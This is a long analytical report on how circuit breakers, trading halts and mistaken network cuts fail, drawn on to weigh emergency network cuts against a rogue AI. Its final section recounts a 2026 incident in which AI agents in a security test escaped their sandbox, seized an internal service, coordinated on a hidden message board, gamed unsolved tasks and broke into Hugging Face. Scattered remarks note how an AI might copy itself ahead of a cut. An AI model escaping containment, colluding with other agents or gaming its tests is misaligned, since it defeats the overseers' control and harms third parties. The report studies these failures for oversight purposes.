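In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band in this way 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, 22.5 per cent more than in 2024. Waiting 15 seconds therefore avoided about eight pauses in nine. The committee does not separately count pauses caused by faulty data, so even this unusually well-measured alarm has no published false-alarm rate.

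### 24 August 2015: too many pauses and no halt

Share prices opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015. Exchanges paused trading in single securities 1,278 times that day, according to an SEC research note cited in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange. These 327 averaged more than three pauses each, while 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had none.

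The market-wide breaker did not trigger, although the market had probably fallen far enough. According to the SEC note's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 a.m., and the basket of shares it held was down 8 per cent at its low. But the published index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent, because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. The missed halt may have done no harm, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

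The same late openings help explain why funds paused. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this safely when many of the shares had not opened and others kept pausing, because nobody knew what the fund's holdings were worth. Traders offered to buy less, so a burst of selling pushed the fund's price to the edge of its band and the fund paused too. Traders could not use a paused fund to hedge their positions in the shares, which presumably made them more cautious about the shares as well.

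WisdomTree, which sells such funds, points out that its fund of Japanese shares traded in an orderly way that morning although the Japanese market was closed. Traders had clear closing prices to start from. By this reasoning, shares can be harder to value when their market keeps stopping and starting than when it is closed. WisdomTree has an interest in blaming the pauses for what happened to funds, but the comparison is a good one.

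Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile and all of Nasdaq's shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared which of 926 funds had paused. The quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most standing orders were five times as likely as the quarter that lost the fewest. The largest difference was for funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely, which were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least closely. Investors who wanted to get out of American shares quickly probably sold those closely matched funds first.

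Two rules made matters worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, limited how far a price could move when trading resumed, so a fund that had fallen much too far could not return to a sensible price in one step. Financial Advisor reported that the SEC's staff thought these limits might have prolonged the halts. The other rule set the first reference price for shares and funds that had no trade in their opening auction. It used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which can be far from any sensible price when few people are trading. If someone offers $20 for a $50 share and the only seller wants $60, the midpoint is $40, and an ordinary trade at $50 falls outside the band. The exchanges found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade, according to the SEC, and they changed the rule in July 2016.

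### 24 January 2023: auctions that never ran

There was no panic in the market on 24 January 2023. The evening before, NYSE staff had started the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automatic check then failed, partly because the backup was still on. Staff knew that the maintenance was incomplete, assumed that this alone explained the failure, and marked the check as passed.

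According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), the backup sent out quotes with a price of zero for 2,824 of the 3,421 shares listed on NYSE. The quotes went to the central feed that combines prices from all exchanges, and from there back to NYSE. Staff found the backup running and shut it down at 1:48 a.m., but did not know about the zero quotes. The main system treated the quotes as proof that the day's opening auctions had already happened, so at 9:30 a.m. it skipped the auctions and went straight to ordinary trading.

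An opening auction collects the waiting orders and finds a single price for them. Without an auction, the first trade in each stock matched whatever orders were left, and the price band formed around that trade. In 84 stocks, the first price was so far from the rest of the market that a pause was inevitable. One stock's price moved by more than 27 per cent within milliseconds.

Staff investigated the pauses at once and confirmed that quotes had stayed at the edge of the bands long enough to trigger a pause, but they did not find out why the bands were in the wrong place. At 9:48 NYSE published the notice "STATUS: NORMAL". Staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many shares had missed one.

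NORAD's officers could check a suspicious display against radars that had no connection to the fault, but NYSE's error went out to the central feed and came back looking like outside confirmation. NYSE has since given the main system its own record of which auctions have run, and now requires a second person to approve any decision to mark a failed check as passed.

The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades. It also excluded about 1,369 trades in the 84 shares from the day's official highs and lows, according to its statement in Markets Media (2023). It paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed for losses. In 2026, it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

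### 3 June 2024: Berkshire Hathaway at $185

The next large failure came on the morning of 3 June 2024. The central feed for NYSE-listed shares published faulty price bands, which halted up to 40 securities, according to the NYSE statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024). The feed's operators were introducing new software at the time. They fixed the fault after about 45 minutes by switching to a backup data centre that ran a different version of the software, according to Bangkok Post's *NYSE fixes issue that showed 99% drops, triggered trading halts* (2024).

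Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, took longer to recover. At about 9:50 a.m. the price of its Class A shares fell within seconds from about $622,000 to about $185, and NYSE halted them until 11:35. Interactive Brokers' *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (2024), the brokerage's letter to the SEC, describes how news of the price spread on social media during the halt and many small investors placed orders to buy at any price, presumably hoping to pay $185. Sellers were scarce, so the shares reopened at $648,000 and climbed to $741,971 in 98 seconds. The price then dropped by more than $100,000 in a few seconds.

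That evening NYSE said it would cancel all the erroneous trades at or below $603,718.30, Fortune (2024) reported. But it let the trades at the highest prices stand. The exchanges' rules forbid them to cancel a trade made inside the published price band, which is meant to prevent wild prices. Berkshire's band was 10 per cent either way, or more than $60,000, and it had moved up with the price because the reference price was an average of very recent trades. Without the band, the older rule would have let NYSE review trades more than 3 per cent from the reference price.

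Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million. NYSE compensated some firms but rejected all of Interactive Brokers' claims. The firm therefore had a grievance when it wrote to the SEC, but its account of the reopening is persuasive. NYSE did not cancel the $185 trades until nearly 4 p.m., so $185 remained the latest displayed price throughout the halt. If NYSE had corrected the price before reopening the shares, many of those customers might have withdrawn their orders.

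### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the lower trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the upper one at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so trading that day lasted about 13 minutes.

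The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Lee and Shen, Reuters, 2016). BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the regulator admitted the breaker had amplified volatility.

China had repeated the American mistake of 1997. Its two triggers were close together, and the second one shut the market for the day. When a 5 per cent fall halted trading for 15 minutes, anyone who needed to sell could see that a further 2 per cent fall would leave them unable to trade until the next day. The MWCB Working Group suggests that the same arrangement may have added to the selling in 1997.

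### Can a breaker cause the fall it is meant to stop?

Traders who fear that a halt is near sell sooner, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker can cause some halts that would not otherwise have happened.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures, which are contracts on the index's future value. As the index approached a trigger, a further fall did not become more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise, but sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. Closeness to the same levels had no such effect in a comparison period without breakers when the index also made a large move. Demand to trade immediately also rose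 near the trigger, while the supply of standing orders did not. This is decent evidence for a magnet effect, though it comes from a breaker that existed for only four trading days. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao also conclude that the halts contributed to volatility, and that they delayed the market in finding a price.

Jian and colleagues list several studies of other markets that found a magnet effect and several that did not, most of them about price limits on single shares. The main American evidence on market-wide breakers comes from March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 triggered the 7 per cent breaker four times in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 per cent but turned back before reaching the trigger, and on 16 March it fell as much as 12.18 per cent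 without reaching the next trigger at 13 per cent. This evidence covers only a few days. A 15-minute halt also gives sellers much less to fear than a closure for the rest of the day, which could explain why China had a magnet effect and the United States apparently did not. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent trigger, which closes the market until the next trading day.

A network cut could also have a magnet effect. An AI that expected officials to disconnect a region would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere sooner, and if it could observe the trigger, it would know how long it had.

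The group also concluded that the March halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, every S&P 500 company reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices became steadier afterwards. The first two points are solid, but the steadier prices are weaker evidence that the halts worked. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market opening, prices usually become steadier after the first 15 minutes of trading, and nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without the halts. The exchanges and trading firms were also assessing a system they ran or used. The halts seem to have done little damage and may have helped.

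### Why a wrong halt is usually bearable

A mistaken pause in a single share does limited damage mainly because it ends on schedule, whether or not anyone has understood the error. In January 2023, the 84 shares probably began trading again while NYSE's staff still believed the wrong explanation. Ending a pause early is also fairly safe, because trading can be paused again if the share is still in trouble.

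Officials would have good reason not to put a timer on a network cut. If the alarm was real, the AI would still be there when the links came back, and a few minutes of connection might be enough for it to spread. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to keep such measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. But if the alarm was false, that rule keeps the network down until someone proves there is no threat.

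Even on an exchange, trading does not always resume as soon as a halt is lifted. On 31 March 2015, NYSE Arca mistakenly halted 134 securities on every American exchange. It lifted the halt after about 20 minutes, but its own trading did not resume until about two hours later, according to the SEC.

Exchanges can also cancel trades, because a trade is a ledger entry that can be reversed to put both parties back where they were. But cancellation doesn't help an investor who wanted to sell during a mistaken halt and could not, because there is no trade to cancel. Nearly all the harm from a mistaken network cut would likewise come from things that failed to happen, such as a payment that did not go through or an ambulance call that did not connect. Compensation could cover some of the financial losses, but NYSE was paying member firms through an established claims process, while a regional network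 cut would cause losses for almost everyone living there.

Outsiders can learn from these failures because exchanges must by law explain them. Anyone can read what NYSE's staff believed at 9:48 a.m. on 24 January 2023 and why they were wrong, although the SEC took three years to publish it. Officials who cut a network because of secret intelligence about an AI might be unwilling to publish that much, especially if the intelligence was wrong.

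## Networks cut off by mistake: routing blackholes and automated blocking

The missiles on NORAD's displays were an error of detection, because there was no threat. Officials can also make an error of execution, cutting off the wrong thing even when the threat is real. Most of the accidental network cuts that operators have publicly explained were errors of execution, and they often began with an order to do something small.

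| Date | What the operator was trying to do | What became unreachable | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2008 | Block YouTube inside Pakistan | YouTube, for users around the world | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| 30 August 2020 | Block traffic from one address | Much of CenturyLink's network | 4½ to 5½ hours |
| 4 October 2021 | Measure network capacity | All of Facebook's services | Nearly 6 hours |
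| 27 June 2024 | Unknown | Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service, from over 300 networks | Up to 3 hours 25 minutes |

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. The obvious way for a provider to do this is to set its own routers to drop traffic to YouTube's addresses. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, wrote the same day in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) that Pakistan Telecom had instead set up its own destination for those addresses, so that its customers' traffic would go there. The addresses were correct, but the new route also reached PCCW Global, a carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, and PCCW passed it on to everyone else.

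Routers abroad used the false route because it was more specific than the true one, even though YouTube's own announcement remained visible throughout. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them, including the three that youtube.com used. When two routes cover the same address, a router uses the one for the smaller block. This rule lets engineers send part of a network's traffic a different way, but it also means that any router that receives a false route for a small block will use it over the true route for a larger one, however far the false route has travelled.

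The route could travel that far because each operator relied on the one before it. PCCW could have accepted only announcements for addresses that Pakistan Telecom was entitled to announce. An analysis on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, calls this a problem of "transitive trust" and says that providers can and should set such limits.

*YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the registry that manages internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs the event from the registry's monitoring points. The false route reached its greatest extent within two minutes, and YouTube took 80 minutes to react. YouTube first announced the same block of 256 addresses, but this recovered only part of the traffic, because routers with two routes to identical blocks choose by other criteria, such as the number of networks along the way. Eleven minutes later it announced two blocks of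 128 addresses. Routers should have preferred these smaller blocks wherever they received them, but only 21 of the networks that send data to RIPE NCC received one, whereas 105 received the block of 256.

Operators often refuse routes for very small address blocks, partly to protect themselves from false routes. Ulevitch (2008) noted in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, a message to an operators' mailing list, that YouTube's upstream providers seemed to have rejected even its first correction, and warned that strict filters can hurt the customer they are meant to protect. PCCW ended the incident by withdrawing the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated. It kept carrying the routes of other Pakistani networks, so the repair did not cut off the country.

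### CenturyLink, 2020: a rule that kept coming back

In August 2020 a customer asked CenturyLink, an American Tier 1 carrier, to block traffic from a single address. Engineers can do this with flowspec, an extension of BGP that distributes filtering rules to many routers almost at once. Someone entered the rule with wildcards instead of the address, and the filters that should have caught the mistake failed. CenturyLink gave its customers this explanation, according to *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, which Medina and Kesavan wrote for the monitoring company ThousandEyes.

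When a CenturyLink router applied the rule, it now lost its BGP connections to the company's other routers. The rule disappeared with them, because a flowspec rule lasts only as long as the connection that delivered it. The router then reconnected, received the list of rules again, reached the bad one and dropped its connections again.

Each cycle also sent a burst of routing updates to other networks. *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020), an analysis that Cloudflare's chief executive wrote the same day, reports that updates across the internet rose from at most 2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26. Prince guessed that the load had made it hard for CenturyLink's engineers to log in to their routers. Global traffic fell by 3.5 per cent, nearly all because CenturyLink's American subscribers were offline.

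Customers who tried to switch to another carrier could not stop CenturyLink from attracting their traffic. ThousandEyes withdrew its routes from CenturyLink and shut down the connection, but CenturyLink's routers kept announcing the old routes, which drew traffic into a network that discarded it. In an exchange recorded in Schmidt (2020), *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, the experienced operator Randy Bush called these stuck routes "the more damaging problem" and complained that CenturyLink's formal report ignored them.

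Other carriers helped end the loop by disconnecting from CenturyLink. NTT had begun rerouting traffic by 13:00 UTC, and Telia disconnected at about 14:00 at CenturyLink's request, which reduced the number of updates its routers had to process. Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* quotes a company summary saying that CenturyLink then removed the rule with a configuration change across its whole network. Prince says the outage ended at about 14:30, and Medina and Kesavan say full recovery came an hour later.

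Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, began automatically moving traffic to other carriers within seconds that morning, and connection errors soon fell to about a quarter of their peak. The remaining errors came largely from sites that had no other carrier. This rerouting helps after a mistaken cut, but it would work just as well for a rogue AI's traffic after a deliberate one.

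### Facebook, 2021: locked out of its own buildings

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private worldwide network, the backbone. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, an engineer issued a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, according to the company's post-mortem (Facebook, 2021). When the magazine Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook had nothing to add.

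An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers are in smaller sites around the world. Each site withdraws its route announcements if it cannot reach the data centres, since this normally means the site has a bad connection and users should be sent to another one. With the backbone down, no site could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their announcements. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

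The initial command was an execution error, but the withdrawal was closer to a detection error because each site's rule treated a company-wide failure as a local fault. Limiting how many sites could withdraw at once might have kept Facebook's domain names working, though the apps would still have been down without the backbone.

The outage disabled systems that Facebook's engineers needed to repair it. They could not reach the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but it had designed the buildings to be hard to enter, and the equipment inside was hard to alter even with physical access. The card-key system had also stopped working, according to Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*.

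After restoring the backbone, Facebook brought its services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had never rehearsed the loss of the backbone, but drills in which they deliberately took a data centre or a whole region offline helped them manage the recovery.

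Facebook's outage lasted nearly six hours and affected 3.5 billion users, according to Reuters figures cited in *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026). It also put a load on systems that Facebook did not own. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that Packet Clearing House, which supports internet infrastructure, saw stray DNS traffic rise by 40 per cent worldwide. A government that cut off a large cloud company should expect a similar load on other systems, as millions of devices keep sending requests to services that no longer respond.

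Facebook concluded that strong security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That seems right for one company's apps, but less obviously so for a network that carries emergency calls.

### Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, 2024

Cloudflare runs a free DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1. At 18:51 UTC on 27 June 2024, Eletronet, a network in Brazil, began announcing a route for that single address. Cloudflare's announcement covered a block of 256 addresses, so routers preferred Eletronet's more specific route wherever operators accepted it. Most operators should have rejected it, because networks do not normally exchange routes for blocks smaller than 256 addresses.

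Three Cloudflare engineers, Herdes, Zhang and Ryan, explain in *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024* that the worst damage came from blackholing, in which a carrier discards traffic to an address. Large carriers will do this for a customer's own address on request. One Tier 1 carrier took Eletronet's announcement of 1.1.1.1 as such a request and discarded its own customers' traffic to that address, although Eletronet had no right to ask for this. Another network, Nova, also passed Cloudflare's genuine route to a provider it should not have sent it to. This drew more traffic towards Eletronet, where much of it was lost.

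Users on more than 300 networks in 70 countries lost the service, but they were a small minority of users, fewer than 1 per cent in Britain and Germany. Their small number may be why Cloudflare took 72 minutes to open an incident. The company shut two of its connections with Eletronet and contacted the networks involved. The blackholing seemed to be over by 22:16, and Nova's misdirected route was gone by 02:28 the next morning.

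Herdes and colleagues do not explain why Eletronet announced the address. Engineers have long used 1.1.1.1 for tests inside their own networks because it is easy to remember, so an internal test route may have leaked, much as Pakistan's internal route did.

Cloudflare's DNS service failed again in July 2025, and observers suspected another false route, this time from an Indian network. Cloudflare then explained that the route had not caused the outage, and Bhatia (2025) added this explanation in an update to the original post, *Cloudflare DNS outage & BGP route hijack*. After one hijack, people are quicker to blame the next outage on another, and officials who had just dealt with a real rogue AI might be similarly quick to see a second.

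### What route validation catches

In 2008 European operators were still discussing digital certificates for internet addresses. Today the holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it and how small a piece that network may announce. Routers that perform route origin validation reject announcements that conflict with these records. According to Herdes and colleagues, such records covered about half of all announced blocks by 2024. If YouTube had published one and PCCW had checked it, PCCW would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's route instead of passing it on.

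Validation does not protect users whose network does not apply it. Cloudflare had published a record for its block of addresses, and Eletronet's route violated that record in two ways, by naming the wrong network and by covering too few addresses. Several operators accepted the route anyway. Validation also misses other faults, even where operators apply it properly.

| Fault | Does origin validation catch it? |
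|---|---|
| The wrong network announces a block | Yes, if a record exists |
| A network announces too small a piece of a block | Yes, if the record sets a limit |
| A network passes on a genuine route to a neighbour that should not get it | No |
| A network asks a carrier to blackhole someone else's address | Usually not |
| A network withdraws its own routes by mistake | No |
| A carrier sends its own routers a bad filtering rule | No |

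Nova's announcement passed origin validation because it correctly named Cloudflare as the origin. The error was in the path, which origin validation does not check. In a newer system, ASPA, each network signs a list of the providers that may carry its routes onward, so other operators can recognise a path that the lists rule out. ASPA works only if large carriers use it, and Cloudflare now tracks how many networks have adopted it.

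Blackhole requests are harder to check because they usually concern a single address. Cloudflare's record doesn't allow routes for single addresses, so a carrier that applied it strictly would reject Cloudflare's own request. Allowing these routes would take thousands of extra records, and each would make it easier for someone impersonating Cloudflare to capture that address. Carriers therefore rely on looser lists in public registries. Engineers proposed a separate record of who may request a blackhole, but the proposal expired.

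These checks make it safer for a government to block an address at home, because a false route that leaks abroad will probably not spread as far as Pakistan's did. For the same reason, a government could not count on false routes to make a rogue AI unreachable abroad. The checks would not stop carriers from withdrawing their own routes, the method Vermeer examined, because a withdrawal leaves no route to validate.

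### Italy's 30-minute blocks

Since early 2024 Italy has run Piracy Shield, a permanent system for urgent network blocks against illegal streaming, mainly of football. A copyright holder submits a list of internet addresses or domain names, with evidence of illegal streaming, and every Italian provider must block them within 30 minutes. The platform stores the evidence, but neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator, assesses it before the block takes effect. The copyright holder is legally responsible for getting the list right.

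The case for blocking this quickly resembles the case for acting fast against a rogue AI. In an answer to the European Commission, published as the Commission's *Messaggio 201* (2025), AGCOM, citing the European Parliament, said that illegal sports streams do most of their harm in the first 30 minutes. The match would be over before a site's owner had given its side.

The system made its first large error within a month of starting. In February 2024 it blocked a Cloudflare address. Companies like Cloudflare put many unrelated sites behind one address, so the block made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy, and the system had no procedure for lifting blocks.

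Blocking by name is more precise, but it can also go wrong. At 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, a copyright holder listed drive.usercontent.google.com for blocking, which Google Drive and YouTube both rely on. Italians lost the two services for several hours. The effects lasted through the next day because DNS servers had stored the false answer and kept giving it out after AGCOM lifted the block. In a mistaken shutdown of the root servers, stored answers would instead soften the effects.

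Parliament changed the law that October. Owners can now ask AGCOM to unblock an address, and it has five days to do so if they show that the address is not being used illegally. But AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks, so many owners cannot easily find out that their address is on it. The new law also allows a block on any address used "predominantly" for illegal activity, but does not define "predominantly".

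### Counting the wrongly blocked sites

Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues made the best measurement of these errors in *90th Minute* (2025). They began with a list of blocks that someone had leaked on GitHub with a note claiming that the data were random. To check whether the list was real, they looked up 7,624 of its internet addresses by hand on an AGCOM status page and the rest on a similar page run by Infotech, an Italian provider. This confirmed 10,918 addresses, of which 98.6 per cent were still blocked on 4 June 2025.

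They then searched records of hundreds of millions of domain names, and about 1.8 billion names from website security certificates, for sites that depended on a blocked address or name. They left out every name that Piracy Shield had listed, assuming those were used for piracy. Finally, they opened the sites that still responded and judged what each was for.

| | Still affected in June 2025 | Affected earlier |
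|---|---|---|
| Names that depended on a blocked address or name | 7,114 | 7,742 |
| Websites that responded | 1,931 | 2,220 |
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 | 665 |
| Involved in streaming | 617 | 411 |

They could not classify most of the rest, which included unused domains and pages that refused access, so the 1,175 unrelated sites are a minimum. Those sites included hotels, restaurants, a car mechanic and a nunnery. The page Telecom Italia used to tell users that a site was blocked was also on a blocked address for a time.

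Blocks on just 131 addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated sites still affected. Those addresses were about 1.2 per cent of all those blocked at the time, so on this evidence most blocks did no confirmed harm to anyone else. But the low error rate is little reassurance, because the harm per mistake varied enormously. Three of the blocks each took down more than 60 unrelated sites, and the block on the Cloudflare address in February 2024 took down 40,000.

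Names were affected for about 320 days on average. For past harm, the researchers counted only blocks still in force in June 2025. The average therefore leaves out mistakes that had already been corrected, and it describes neglected errors better than typical ones.

Many of these blocks were probably right when they began. Streamers often rent addresses and move on after a block, and the next tenant inherits the block. The researchers found 453 addresses that were leased out only after being blocked, and 451 of them were still blocked. In one case, a Portuguese hosting company rented an address from Hetzner, a German firm, without knowing that Italy had blocked it in February 2024. That May, 325 domain names that relied on the address were disrupted for 16 days. The company noticed when it lost email contact with Italian customers. It asked Hetzner for a different address and never learned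 the cause of the problem.

The streamers seem to have coped better. Of 6,630 blocked names with a usable history, 61 per cent later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the list. Some of those moves may have had ordinary reasons, but the pattern suggests that many targets escaped the block, which then affected whoever used their old addresses next. An AI that could copy itself would be able to escape in the same way.

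According to the study, the platform is also a security risk, because anyone who broke into it could order every Italian provider to block a bank or a hospital. The providers would have half an hour to comply and no formal way to object. AGCOM keeps a list of protected addresses, but it may have gaps, because even the operators of critical services often do not know every outside system they depend on.

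### AGCOM's defence and the position in 2026

AGCOM had dismissed much of the early criticism, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield*. In early 2026, one of its commissioners, Massimiliano Capitanio, gave a fuller defence in response to an attack by Cloudflare's chief executive. Biondi's *Cloudflare shows it wants to stop piracy* quotes him calling the measures "targeted and proportionate". He said that AGCOM had issued about 60,000 blocking orders and received only two complaints, of which one was rejected and the other ended with a penalty for someone involved in piracy. He argued that there would be thousands of complaints if the system were blocking innocent sites indiscriminately.

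Capitanio's argument conflicts with the Twente study, though he was not replying to it. The number of complaints is a good measure of error only if victims know what happened and whom to tell. The Portuguese company knew neither, and a site in Albania or France might never notice that it had no visitors from Italy.

His colleague Elisa Giomi has been more critical. Il Sole 24 Ore reported in January that she voted against AGCOM's fine of about €14 million on Cloudflare for refusing to carry out blocks. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that she publicly disputed the regulator's official figures in June.

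Cloudflare appealed against the fine in March, and objects in *Standing up for the open Internet* that private companies can order blocks "without oversight, transparency, or due process". The administrative court in Rome rejected its case on 24 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*. Cloudflare said it would appeal again, according to Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. The blocking system has kept growing, and by October it had blocked more than 121,000 domain names and 20,000 internet addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

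Some critics would restrict blocking rather than end it. Società Internet (2026), the Italian chapter of the Internet Society, accepts it where the public faces a clear risk, provided that the authorities choose the method with the least collateral damage. The Twente researchers would stop blocking by IP address altogether. In *An Italian case study* (2025), a summary for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, they also ask for time limits, public reports and a faster way to lift blocks.

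Time limits look like the most valuable of these changes. A match lasts about two hours, but most of the harm the study measured came from blocks that were still in place months after the stream ended. France puts an end date on its blocks, and the researchers think this is probably why it has had few complaints. A rogue AI incident has no scheduled end, but an expiry date would at least force someone to decide whether each block was still worth keeping.

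### Better detection would not have prevented these errors

Pakistan Telecom knew which site it wanted to block, and CenturyLink's customer had named the address. More certainty about the threat would not have helped either of them. Suppose that officials cut a network when the probability of a real threat is p, and that a cut misses its target with probability e. The chance that they hit a real threat is p(1 − e). If p is 95 per cent and e is 20 per cent, that chance is 76 per cent. Improving detection so that p rises to 99 per cent would increase the chance to only 79 per cent, while halving e instead would increase it to about 86 per cent.

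A detection error may also be harder to recognise afterwards than an execution error. If officials cut off a region and no AI attack follows, they may think the cut worked, but they would also see no attack if there had never been an AI. Victims of an execution error can at least report it, if they can find out who cut them off.

Nobody can estimate e from the four famous outages, because operators routinely block addresses without incident and do not publish how often. At least 1.2 per cent of Piracy Shield's address blocks were hitting unrelated websites, which gives a rough figure for one part of e. That figure covers small blocks against football streamers and excludes blocks that missed because the streamer had already moved. A hurried cut across a whole region, against an AI trying to avoid it, would probably have a much higher e.

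## OpenAI's 2026 incident: an alarm that did not stop the run

Two weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool gave OpenAI's staff an accurate warning. They investigated, traced the warning to a test called ExploitGym, and let the test continue. ExploitGym measures whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates of the main decisions.

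| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reaching the internet without permission, and one using an improvised message board | No stop reported |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity on the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym | Advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4 and 5 July | An internal service failed, and they found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
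| 7 July | Repairs in place | Restarted the security tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, made the link and blocked ExploitGym from running |

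### Why the June alert looked harmless

The tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which are open. On an office network this would suggest an intruder. The responders found that the sweep came from ExploitGym, and that the agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages and move around the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff then advised against stopping. They most likely assumed the traffic was part of the test, since a test that asks agents to attack software will produce traffic that looks like an attack. That would be the reverse of NORAD's error in 1979, when its staff briefly mistook a test for an attack.

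The staff's explanation was correct but incomplete, because it did not establish whether the agents were staying inside the test. The agents had gained administrator control of the internal service the day before the alert, and staff did not discover this until 5 July.

The June responders knew about the message board, and another team had seen an agent using it in May, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board and of what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists both sightings among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" instead of "could" in a summary published the same day.

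No outsider has published a review of the June decision. For six days, OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

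### What an earlier stop would have cost and saved

Stopping the run on 27 June would have delayed the measurement of some unreleased models, a delay OpenAI's customers would not have noticed. Letting it continue allowed a break-in in which agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Even two weeks without the test would have done little harm by comparison.

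A stop might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI interrupted the tests in July and the break-in happened anyway. Staff rebuilt the service, closed the weakness they had found and restarted on 7 July. Soon after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route. NYSE's staff had made a similar mistake in January 2023, when they shut down the backup system without finding out what it had already done.

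The July repairs did not address why so many agents were looking for a way out. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task legitimately kept looking for other ways to pass it. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June, made the same kind of repair and restarted two days later, the agents would probably have got out again. To prevent that, the stop would have had to last until someone understood what the agents were doing.

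### The 30-minute rule

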